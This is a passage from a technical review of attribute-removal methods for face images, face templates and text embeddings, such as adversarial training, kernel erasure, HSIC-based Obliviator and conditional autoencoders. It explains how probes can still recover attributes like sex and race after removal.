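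In principle, either form could also remove nonlinear information. The lowest average log loss any classifier can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the attribute, $H(C\mid R)$. An encoder trained with the reversed gradient against a perfect adversary would therefore minimise the mutual information between attribute and embedding. A real adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, so its loss overestimates the remaining uncertainty.

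### Altering the photograph

In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the photograph itself, so that existing face recognition software could still use the result. They trained a network that redraws a grey-scale face, blending in an average male or female face. The network's loss has three parts. The first keeps the picture realistic. The second keeps the person recognisable by comparing embeddings from a ready-made face recognition network before and after the change. The third rewards the network when a sex classifier misclassifies a face blended with the average of the opposite sex.

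The sex classifier was 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, and the team froze it before training the redrawing network. Only the redrawing network could adapt during that training, because the frozen classifier could not learn from the altered pictures. The method also requires knowing a person's sex to choose the average face of the opposite sex.

The team tested the pictures on two sex classifiers that had played no part in training. The error rate of the first, a commercial product, rose from 2.2% to 13.6% on CelebA and from 9.3% to 26.9% on the AR-face dataset. The error rate of the second, a research program called IntraFace, rose from 33.4% to 72.5% on LFW. This hides little, since reversing IntraFace's answers would make 72.5% of them correct. At a false match rate of 1%, a commercial face matcher's true match rate on LFW fell from 90.3% to 83.5%.

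Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019), in *FlowSAN*, then chained several such networks. Each network altered the previous one's output and was trained against a different sex classifier. They tested the result with six unseen sex classifiers and four face matchers on four photograph collections. With three networks in the chain, the classifiers' average equal error rate rose from 10% to 49%, about the level of guessing. The matchers' average true match rate, at a false match rate of 0.1%, fell from 76.3% to 61.9%.

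Adding two more networks raised the equal error rate for sex to 64%, which is worse than guessing, and reduced the true match rate to 35.4%. Mirjalili and colleagues recognised that reversing the classifier's answers would then reveal sex, and recommended stopping at three networks. But the right number depends on the classifier, and the person altering a picture does not know which classifier someone will later use on it.

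*PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) lets the user choose which of sex, age and race to hide in a picture of a face. One network alters the picture, a second scores how real the result looks, a third classifies the attributes, and a fourth measures whether the face still matches the original. The altering network must also be able to turn the changed picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

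The tests again used only unseen classifiers. The equal error rate for sex rose to between 20% and 40% with commercial software and to over 60% with two research programs. For race, with two groups, it rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. The typical error in estimated age rose from about 5 years to between 15 and 20 when the target was an older face, but hardly changed when the target was middle age. Three unseen face matchers performed almost as well on the altered pictures as on the originals.

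PrivacyNet's attribute classifier learned during training, but only from unaltered photographs, so it could not adapt to the changes. The classifiers in all three evaluations were unseen during training, but they too had learned to predict sex only from ordinary faces. An attacker who has the altering program can run it on photographs of people whose sex is known and train a new classifier on the results.

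In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) used a face recognition network to embed CelebA pictures that the semi-adversarial network of 2017 had altered, then trained a new sex classifier on the embeddings. It was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.5% on embeddings of the originals. The alterations had changed how sex appeared in the pictures without removing it, so a new classifier could learn to predict it from labelled examples.

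Later work suggests that this weakness is general. *PrivacyProber* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) attacked several leading methods for suppressing attributes in face images, using three public photograph collections. It recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information against every method, although some methods held up much better than others. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues proposed test protocols based on the principle, also used in cryptography, that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows the protection method and adapts to it.

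### Altering the embedding

SensitiveNets leaves both the photograph and the original network alone and adds a small trained transform that turns each embedding into a new one. Its loss for recognition uses triplets, like FaceNet's. The penalty for each face is

$$\log\bigl(1+|0.9-P(D)|\bigr) ,$$

where $P(D)$ is the probability that a sex or ethnicity classifier gives to one fixed answer $D$, such as "male". The aim is for the classifier to answer "male" with 90% confidence for everybody. If it succeeds, the answer is as uninformative as 50% for everybody would be.

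Morales and colleagues built the transform one layer at a time and retrained the attribute classifiers after each layer, so that the next layer could remove what remained. They found they needed at least three layers. The layers are all linear, so apart from rescaling the embeddings to length 1, together they amount to a single linear transform, and the method in effect uses adversarial training to search for a better projection.

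They then trained three kinds of classifier from scratch on the transformed embeddings:

| Classifier | Sex: before | After | Ethnicity (3 groups): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.7% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 55.1% |
| Support vector machine | 96.2% | 56.3% | 98.2% | 54.1% |
| Random forest | 95.1% | 54.6% | 97.3% | 53.5% |

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result for sex as a fall in accuracy from 97.7% to 54.6%, but this compares the neural network before removal with the random forest after it. The best attacker's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 58.8%. For ethnicity, the best attacker reached 55.1% after removal, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy at deciding whether two LFW pictures show the same person fell from 98.4% to 95.8%.

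The removal was weaker on CelebA, where a new neural network still predicted sex with 65.7% accuracy and a support vector machine with 67.3%. These tests are stricter than those used for the image methods, because the classifiers were trained on transformed data. But the main test used only 9,000 training images, and an attacker with more data might do better.

PASS also transforms finished embeddings. Its encoder, a single layer, reduces an ArcFace embedding from 512 numbers to 256. Several adversaries, each a neural network with two hidden layers, are trained to predict the attribute from the result. The encoder's penalty counts only the adversary whose predictions are furthest from equal probabilities. Dhar and colleagues chose this rule because an embedding is safe only if no classifier can predict the attribute from it.

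A new classifier was trained on 60,000 transformed embeddings and tested on 20,000 others from the same collection, with equal numbers of men and women. It predicted sex with 82.1% accuracy from the original ArcFace embeddings, 73.7% after PASS, and 68.4% after an extended version of PASS that also removed information about race. The true match rate at a false match rate of $10^{-3}$ fell from 97.4% to 96.2% with PASS and to 95.0% with the extended version.

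An accuracy of 73.7% is far from removal, and the real leakage may be higher. The same kind of classifier predicted sex from untreated ArcFace embeddings with only 82.1% accuracy, while Öztürk and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0%. The two studies used different photographs, which may explain part of the gap, but a weak classifier would also explain it.

Both teams also wanted fairer decisions, but the results were mixed. Morales and colleagues trained classifiers for attractiveness on data in which women made up 70% of the faces labelled attractive. Without removal, the classifiers' recognition rate was about 30 percentage points higher for attractive women than for attractive men. SensitiveNets reduced the difference to less than 7 points. With PASS, the difference between men's and women's true match rates fell from 1.3 to 1.0 percentage points at a false match rate of $10^{-3}$,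 but rose from 1.5 to 2.3 points at $10^{-4}$.

### An adversary at chance, and a later attacker that succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial removal on Twitter messages, in an experiment designed so that the adversary and the later attacker were directly comparable. The encoder read a message word by word and produced an embedding. The main task was to predict either whether the message had originally contained a happy or sad emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race, sex and age, each divided into two groups. Each dataset had about 160,000 messages for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers in every combination of task label and attribute, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

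A program assigned the race labels based on each author's location and choice of words, so the labels track dialect closely, which makes race unusually easy to predict from these texts. People assigned the age and sex labels after checking the profiles of 436 users.

After 50 rounds of adversarial training on the emoji task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same messages. This classifier was 56.0% accurate. With 10,000 test messages, chance alone would typically move the result by only about half a percentage point. On messages the encoder had not seen in training, the new classifier's accuracy was 59.7%.

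The same thing happened with every pair of task and attribute that they tried. The adversary ended near 50%, and the later attacker did clearly better:

| Task and attribute | Attacker without removal | Attacker after removal | Task accuracy without removal | Task accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji type, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
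| Mention, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing race by more than a third on one task and by more than half on the other, but it removed very little information about sex and age. In all four cases, anyone who looked only at the adversary's performance would have concluded that no information about the attribute was left. Öztürk and colleagues later found the same gap between the adversary's and the attacker's performance with face templates.

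One possible explanation was overfitting, in which the encoder hides the attribute in the training messages but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of the training messages and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers were still 58.1% to 64.3% accurate, so the encoder had not hidden the attribute even in the training messages.

Next they looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five adversaries. An attacker reached 67.8% when the word embeddings came from the protected encoder and the part that combines words came from the unprotected one. The opposite combination gave 59.3%. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words, though the word embeddings also contributed. Rare words used mostly by one group may have appeared too seldom for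 training to neutralise them. The messages that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which supports this explanation.

Another possible reason is that, during training, the adversary always faces an encoder that has just changed to defeat it. Suppose one number in the embedding is positive for women and negative for men. As soon as the adversary learns this, the encoder can reverse the signs, and the adversary's accuracy collapses even though the number still reveals everyone's sex. A later attacker faces a frozen encoder, so it can train for as long as it needs to learn which sign corresponds to which sex.

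### When the classifier is a poor stand-in for the attribute

Training a new attacker reveals information that the adversary missed. Kumar and colleagues raise a different problem. A classifier may predict an attribute from features that represent something else, so its accuracy is a poor guide to which features training should remove.

Their argument begins with an ideal case in which some numbers in the embedding depend only on the attribute, others depend only on the task, and the attribute's own numbers are enough to predict it perfectly. Even then, a linear classifier for the attribute can use the task numbers if it maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task numbers happen to agree with the attribute for the examples nearest the boundary, the classifier gives these numbers some weight because doing so moves those examples further from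 the boundary, even though it does not improve accuracy.

The same incentive affects the task classifier in adversarial removal. Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with embeddings made up of two numbers, one for profession and one for sex, which the encoder must compress into a single score. In an example with eight people, let $p$ be the profession number, positive for doctors and negative for teachers, and let $s$ be 1 for women and −1 for men.

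| People | Score using profession only, $p$ | Slanted score, $p+0.5s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two women doctors | 1, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Two men doctors | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Two women teachers | −2, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Two men teachers | −1, −3 | −1.5, −3.5 |

Both scores separate doctors from teachers perfectly with a threshold of zero. A sex classifier with the same threshold gets half the people right on either score, because each side has two women and two men. But the slanted score has a larger margin for profession, 1.34 compared with 1 after adjusting for the length of the direction. Training that maximises the margin will therefore select the slanted score, which uses sex, and the sex classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal this.

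The example also shows how much depends on the sex classifier. When the score uses only profession, women and men have the same average score, but when it is slanted, their averages are 0.5 and −0.5. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe could achieve a lower log loss on the slanted score than a constant guess. Accuracy at a fixed threshold misses this difference, which the log loss or a comparison of averages would reveal. The second part of Kumar and colleagues' theorem accounts for this. Under stronger assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, the encoder gains more on the task from using sex than it loses through the adversary's penalty, so the combined objective still favours the slanted score.

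The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions: the attribute and the task must already occupy separate numbers in the representation, the original encoder must be frozen, the new layer and both classifiers must be linear, and the two labels must agree for the examples nearest the boundary. A real encoder with nonlinear adversaries meets few of these conditions. The theorem proves that the failure can happen even when conditions look favourable, but it doesn't show how often.

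Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial removal on language models trained for several tasks, including deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The unwanted concept in that task was negation, because words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions. They compared each model's accuracy on examples that break the usual association with that of a "clean" model that could not have learned it. Adversarial removal reduced the dependence on negation but did not eliminate it. In two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's sex and race, it made no significant difference. When they started from a clean model for the contradiction task, adversarial training made the model begin to use negation.

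They also found a version of this problem in INLP, which repeatedly deletes the direction a linear classifier uses. If the classifier for sex gives the profession number a weight of 1 and the sex number a weight of 2, deleting its direction changes the profession number from $p$ to $0.8p-0.4s$. A profession classifier that had used only the profession number now receives a mixture of the two numbers. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing, and enough of them can reduce the whole embedding to zero.

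Kumar and colleagues tested this with clean classifiers, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. One classifier detected number words in artificial sentences, and the concept to remove was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. Stopping INLP when accuracy first dropped left a classifier that depended on sentence length. In a dataset where the two labels agreed for 80% of the sentences, changing only the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The researchers kept the task classifiers frozen in these tests, which makes the damage look larger than it would if they had retrained them on the edited embeddings.

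How serious the objection is depends on why the information is being removed. Someone who wants a model to stop relying on sex needs to know which features the model uses. A probe can't show this, because it may detect sex in features that the task classifier ignores. Kumar and colleagues make this point against Elazar and Goldberg's interpretation of their own results. For privacy, it doesn't matter whether a thief infers the sex of a template's owner from a "sex feature" or from something correlated with sex.

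### Stronger, more numerous and older adversaries

The strongest defense of adversarial training is that the adversaries in these failures were too weak. A larger adversary might detect traces of the attribute that a small one misses, several adversaries might detect different traces, and one that can still detect the attribute in the encoder's earlier representations could stop the encoder from returning to them.

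Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This reduced the later attacker's accuracy for sex from 58.5% to 55.4%, but no larger adversary improved on the original for race in the emoji task. Raising the weight $\lambda$ to 3 made race easier to recover in that task, where the attacker's accuracy was 60.2%. With $\lambda$ at 5, the model could no longer learn the emoji task.

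Several adversaries with different random starting weights worked better. With five, the attacker's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8% for race and from 58.5% to 54.1% for sex. But two adversaries did worse than one for race, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding layers and randomly switching off parts of the embedding did not help further. When race was correlated with the emoji label, an attacker still reached 58.6% accuracy against five adversaries, and some of the other remedies raised this to nearly 70%.

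Dhar and colleagues explain why adding more adversaries may achieve little. Suppose the encoder stores sex in one part of the embedding, A. If all the adversaries train on this embedding, they all learn to predict sex from A. The encoder then moves the information to another part, B, and the adversaries all learn to use B and forget A. The encoder can then move the information back to A without penalty, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

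PASS therefore trains only one adversary in each round and freezes the others. While that adversary learns to predict the attribute from arrangement B, a frozen one can still predict it from arrangement A, so the encoder incurs a penalty if it returns to A. After a number of rounds, PASS restarts all the adversaries so that the encoder does not adapt too closely to a particular set.

Dhar and colleagues compared the two schedules with the same number of adversaries, three for ArcFace and four for another face recognition network, Crystalface. The figures are the accuracy of a new sex classifier:

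| Network | No removal | All adversaries trained every round | One trained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 82.1% | 81.8% | 73.7% |
| Crystalface | 86.7% | 86.4% | 80.5% |

Training all the adversaries together removed almost none of the information that the new classifier could use. Changing the schedule made a clear difference, which supports the explanation that the encoder had been cycling. But three or four adversaries can cover only a few arrangements, and the new classifier still did much better than chance. Covering more arrangements may reduce leakage further, but it would make training slower and less stable.

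## Removing nonlinear dependence

Adversarial training removes the information its adversaries can detect, but a newly trained classifier often detects more. The methods in this section instead try directly to make the embeddings independent of the attribute. Most compute a measure of the dependence between the two and change the embeddings until it is close to zero. Their success depends on which kinds of dependence the measure can detect and how well it can be estimated from a finite sample.

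### Linear erasure in a kernel space

The simplest idea is to add nonlinear features and then use linear erasure. In the earlier example, a number $x$ had a mean of 0 in both groups but standard deviations of 1 and 3, so LEACE changed nothing. If we describe each person by the pair $(x, x^2)$, the group averages become (0, 1) and (0, 9), and LEACE replaces $x^2$ with its overall average of 5 for everyone. No weighted sum of the two numbers then helps a probe predict the group. But $x$ is still there, and a probe that squares it is right 74% of the time, as before.

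Kernels extend this idea to far more features. A kernel is a similarity function $k(x,y)$ that equals the dot product of the features of $x$ and $y$, so a program can work with the features without computing them. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, corresponds to infinitely many features.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, deleted a gender direction from word embeddings in the feature spaces of several kernels. They trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary embeddings so that they could test any probe. Before erasure, probes predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a probe that used the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but a polynomial probe with different settings reached 98%. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer reached 97%, and did equally well after erasure with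 every other kernel they tried, including mixtures of kernels. A probe with a sigmoid kernel scored only 49% after erasure with any of the kernels, a result as misleading as the SVM's after INLP.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in a feature space stops probes that are linear in that space, but not probes that use nonlinear patterns in it. Linear erasure would produce independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed, since uncorrelated variables can otherwise still depend on each other.

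### Spreading the groups over the same space

Rate-distortion methods try to make the groups overlap. They borrow a formula from data compression for the number of bits needed to store a set of embeddings with a permitted error $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\Bigl(I+\frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^{\top}\Bigr).$$

The rows of $Z$ are $n$ embeddings of $d$ numbers each, and $R(Z)$ grows with the volume they fill. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) introduced FaRM, an erasure method based on this formula. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to KRaM, which can also remove continuous attributes.

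KRaM trains a neural network to transform the embeddings so as to maximise

$$R(Z\mid K)-\lambda\,|R(Z)-b| .$$

To compute $R(Z\mid K)$, KRaM multiplies each entry of $ZZ^{\top}$ by a number $K_{ij}$ that is larger when people $i$ and $j$ have more similar attributes. For sex, $K_{ij}$ is 1 for two people of the same sex and 0 otherwise, so $R(Z\mid K)$ adds up the volumes of the two groups. Maximising it pushes the embeddings of people of the same sex apart. The second term keeps the total volume near its original value $b$, so each group can expand only into space that the other occupies. If the total could grow freely, the groups might expand without mixing, and a curved boundary could still separate them. The second term also keeps the total from shrinking, which would make the embeddings collapse.

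Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that KRaM reduced a neural probe's accuracy from 100% to 52.6% for gender in word embeddings and from 87.7% to 54.0% for race in tweets. FaRM did about as well, with 53.9% and 54.2%. KRaM lowered the accuracy of sentiment predictions for the tweets from 75.5% to 72.4%. It did more damage to the word embeddings, lowering the correlation between their similarities and human judgements from 0.70 to 0.48. On CelebA photographs, the accuracy of predicting whether a person wore makeup fell only from 85.7% to 69.6% with KRaM.

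A high KRaM score does not imply independence, because the formula is unaffected by some differences between groups. Reversing the sign of every number in every man's embedding would change neither $R(Z)$ nor $R(Z\mid K)$, but it could make men and women easy to tell apart. The low probe accuracies therefore depend on which solution the network finds.

Density matching addresses this weakness by comparing the groups' whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

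$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2E\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random members of one group, $y$ and $y'$ are random members of the other, and $E$ is the average. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ gives an average similarity of 0.577 within the narrow group, 0.229 within the wide group and 0.302 between the groups. The squared MMD is therefore about 0.20, even though the two groups have the same mean. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

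Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that minimises this quantity while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. It worked better when they first used a version of LEACE to remove the difference between the averages. On BERT embeddings of biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced a neural probe's accuracy for sex from 99.4% to 55.9%; always guessing the larger group would give 53.5%. Accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. KRaM reduced accuracy for sex about as much, to 56.4%, but lowered accuracy for profession further, to 51.4%. On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than KRaM on both measures, even when it kept only 15 dimensions. A projection can only delete directions, so it must delete many of them when an attribute is spread nonlinearly across the embedding.

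### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea to any two variables. A linear test would compute the covariance between every number in the embedding and the attribute. HSIC does this for the kernel features of both variables and adds up the squares of the covariances. From $n$ examples one can estimate it as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

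The matrix $K$ now holds the similarity between every two embeddings, and $L$ holds the similarity between the same two people's attributes. $H$ subtracts averages, and the trace, written tr, sums the products of matching entries. The result is large when people with similar attributes also have similar embeddings. If the two groups are equally large and attribute similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD, or about 0.025 in the example.

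With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero in the whole population if and only if the two variables are independent. An estimate from a sample cannot establish independence. Even when the variables are independent, the estimate is usually slightly above zero because groups differ by chance. The estimate may also be low when the variables are dependent, if the dependence is too weak to detect at that sample size or too fine for the kernel's width.

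Shrinking the embeddings can also lower HSIC without removing any information. If we divide every number in the example by 10 and keep the same kernel, the squared MMD falls from 0.20 to 0.004, but a probe can predict the group just as well as before. The next two methods therefore rescale the embeddings before computing HSIC.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, removes the attribute gradually. Write $X$ for the original embedding, $X_i$ for its version at the start of round $i$, $C$ for the attribute and $Y$ for the task label. Each round has two steps:

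1. Train a small neural network that turns $X_i$ into a new embedding $Z$ and minimises
$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C)-\tau_0\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i)-\tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y).$$
The first term penalises dependence on the attribute. The others reward dependence on information worth keeping, with weights $\tau$. Without task labels, the last term drops out.
2. Consider smooth functions of $Z$ that have no covariance with the attribute's features. Among them, find those that vary most closely with $X$, $X_i$ and, if available, $Y$. The values of these functions become the embedding for the next round.

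The second step rewrites the embedding because HSIC adds many separate associations into one number, so a network that minimises the combined objective may lose a weak association that matters for the task. Rewriting makes such information more prominent before the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these rounds, its leakage levelled off above chance, whether it had one hidden layer or four.

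The tests of Obliviator used text embeddings from four language models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B. As in earlier work, the tasks were to predict profession from biographies while hiding sex, and sentiment or mentions from tweets while hiding race, as indicated by dialect. The attackers were a neural network with two hidden layers, trained three times, and an SVM with seven settings. The reported leakage is the highest accuracy among the ten attempts.

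Obliviator reduced leakage to about chance, meaning the accuracy of always naming the larger group. The table shows how far above chance the best earlier method remained on BERT embeddings, in percentage points:

| Setting | Mention, race | Sentiment, race | Profession, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained further on the task, task labels used | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Original BERT, no task labels | 12 | 9 | 8 |

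The choice of probe explains part of the contrast with earlier results. Saillenfest and Lemberger had used a standard neural network as the probe and found KRaM only about 3 points above chance on BERT embeddings of biographies. In Akbari and colleagues' tests, even the best earlier method was 8 points above chance. Differences in training may also have contributed, but one of these tests shows that relying on a single type of probe can be misleading. After erasure by the single network with four hidden layers, neural probes performed at chance while an SVM reached about 80%. When the team applied the second step of Obliviator to reduce the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the SVM, which shows that the information had remained after erasure in a form they had trouble learning.

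They therefore also checked whether a probe with five hidden layers could fit the embeddings it was trained on, since a flexible network can often memorise its training examples even when it learns nothing general. By the end of the erasure, the probe's training accuracy had also fallen almost to chance, which suggests that the groups really did overlap. This is stronger evidence than low accuracy on new data, but it still depends on the probe.

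Removing the last traces of unwanted information takes the longest. On embeddings from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict profession, Obliviator without task labels took 138 seconds to reduce the accuracy of predicting sex from 99.4% to 63%, and another 4,226 seconds to reduce it to chance.

The loss of task accuracy varied between language models. GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off as BERT, while Llama and DeepSeek retained more accuracy for profession at the same leakage. With profession labels, erasing sex from DeepSeek embeddings caused only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate sex and profession better, and that the loss partly reflects how a model represents people rather than a fixed link between the two. But the comparison doesn't isolate capability, because DeepSeek embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and BERT embeddings have 768, and the extra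 dimensions may make separation easier.

A skewed sample made the trade-off much worse. The team changed the share of tweets in African-American English among the happy tweets and reversed the proportions among the sad ones. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions before erasure and after accuracy for race had fallen to 55%:

| Share of African-American English in happy tweets | Before | After |
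|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to biased estimates of HSIC. But even a perfect estimate would not prevent all of the loss, because the task and the attribute are associated in this data, as they were in the chest X-rays. In the most skewed sample, sentiment alone predicts race correctly 80% of the time.

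### Giving the attribute back to a decoder

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve the rest. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to using it for preservation, because a higher HSIC does not necessarily mean that more information survives. In the shrinking example, HSIC falls while the information stays the same.

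They use a conditional autoencoder instead. An encoder turns each embedding $X$ into a code $Z$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct the embedding from the code and the attribute. Training minimises

$$\|X-d(Z,C)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C),$$

averaged over the data. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code has no need to contain it. But the code must contain everything else that the decoder needs. Training requires attribute labels but no task labels, and afterwards the encoder works without either.

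If the code is independent of the attribute, the information it holds about the embedding is

$$I(X;Z)=I(X;Z\mid C)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C).$$

The encoder cannot change $H(X\mid C)$, the uncertainty about the embedding when only the attribute is known. So to keep as much information as possible, it must minimise $H(X\mid Z,C)$, the uncertainty that remains when both the code and the attribute are known. This remaining uncertainty is zero when reconstruction is perfect.

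The theorem built on this result assumes that the attribute $C$ and the remaining content $U$ are independent and together determine the embedding, and that no two combinations of them produce the same embedding. If the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly and the code is independent of $C$, the code holds $H(U)$ bits of information about the embedding. This is the most that any code computed from the embedding and independent of $C$ can hold.

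This theorem proves that a code keeps as much information as possible if it meets both conditions. One of those conditions is that the code is independent of the attribute, so the theorem doesn't prove that training will remove the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training uses finite samples and may not meet these conditions.

Even the maximum amount of information may not be the information a user wants. Suppose that there are only four possible embeddings, all equally common, and compare two codes:

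| Code | Women doctors | Men doctors | Women teachers | Men teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By profession | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both codes are independent of sex, and a decoder given the sex can reconstruct the embedding from either, so both hold the maximum of one bit. But someone who doesn't know the person's sex can't infer anything about their profession from the mixed code. Because the theorem allows either code, only measurements can show whether a trained encoder has kept profession in a usable form.

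The example also shows why the remaining content must be independent of the attribute. If 80% of the men are doctors and 80% of the women are teachers, the code by profession reveals a lot about sex. Then only the mixed code meets both conditions, but it hides profession. Simai and colleagues simulated a milder version in which the attribute depended on one of three hidden quantities. As they strengthened the dependence, leakage stayed at chance, and the code gradually lost information about that quantity but kept information about the other two.

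### How close the trained code comes to independence

Simai and colleagues used the same three kinds of dataset and the same four language models. Their main probe was a neural network with five hidden layers, which they trained three times, counting the best result as leakage. On biographies, the autoencoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. The figures are approximate, and chance for sex is 53.7%:

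| Language model | Accuracy for sex | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher Obliviator figure for BERT comes from the version that uses profession labels, which the autoencoder does not use. On tweets, the autoencoder matched that version for mentions and did better for sentiment at low leakage. For every method, the team trained five models and reported the one with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage, so someone who trains only one model may get a worse result.

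Other probes recovered more in one case, the tweets with the mention task. Chance for race there is 50.1%. A neural network with four hidden layers reached 52.9%, an SVM reached 56.0%, and the simplest of the three, a classifier that looks up the nearest labelled examples, reached 57.3%. All three were within about 3 points of chance on the biographies and within 1 point on the sentiment data.

The most direct evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on a trained probe. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC between codes and attributes on held-out data, then shuffled the attribute labels 500 times to see what values would arise by chance. They rejected independence when the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the codes were independent of the attributes, the test would still reject independence about one time in 20.

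With 1,000 tweets per test, all 20 tests rejected independence for the original BERT embeddings and none did for the erased codes. With 5,000 tweets per test, 13 of 20 tests rejected it for the codes on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. Erasure had reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets, but not to zero. The theorem's conditions therefore did not hold exactly, which the tests with 1,000 tweets did not detect. The remaining dependence may give an attacker only a small advantage, but the tests do not measure its size. An attacker with many labelled examples could exploit more of the dependence than one with few.

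No theorem guarantees that either method will remove an attribute from real embeddings. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem, and the autoencoder's theorem applies only once the autoencoder has achieved independence. The evidence for both methods is that probes failed to recover the attribute and estimates of dependence were low. This evidence is strong for the datasets tested, but each new kind of embedding needs its own tests.

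Neither team tested face templates, and success on text may not carry over. Predicting one of 28 professions with a newly trained classifier is much easier than telling strangers apart at a false match rate of $10^{-3}$. Recognition systems also compare templates directly by cosine similarity, which neither training objective is designed to preserve. The independence assumption is also doubtful for faces, because features such as nose shape help identify individuals but vary with sex and ancestry. A test on faces would need enough people to detect weak dependence, which appeared in the tweets only with larger samples.

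## Trimming, splitting and shuffling face templates

Face recognition researchers have also developed removal methods for stored templates. Some methods delete part of the template, some separate identity from the unwanted attribute, and others rewrite the template so that only a special comparison can match it. Several appeared to hide sex almost completely, but in 2021 a simple test recovered it from templates altered by two of them.

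### Deleting the most telling numbers

*Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019) introduced IVE, which deletes the numbers in a template that are most useful for predicting an attribute. It first trains a large set of decision trees to predict the attribute. Each tree sorts templates with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 17th number is above 0.03. A number scores highly if tests on it apply to many templates and separate the groups well. IVE deletes the highest-scoring numbers, trains new trees on the rest, and repeats.

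According to the summary by Osorio-Roig and colleagues, IVE lowered the accuracy of predicting sex from 94.8% to 77.9% and of predicting age from 68.7% to 50.6% on the ColorFeret portrait collection. The equal error rate for recognition rose only from 3.1% to 3.8%. But an attacker who is right about sex 78% of the time still learns a lot, and some of the drop in accuracy might have come simply from shortening the template.

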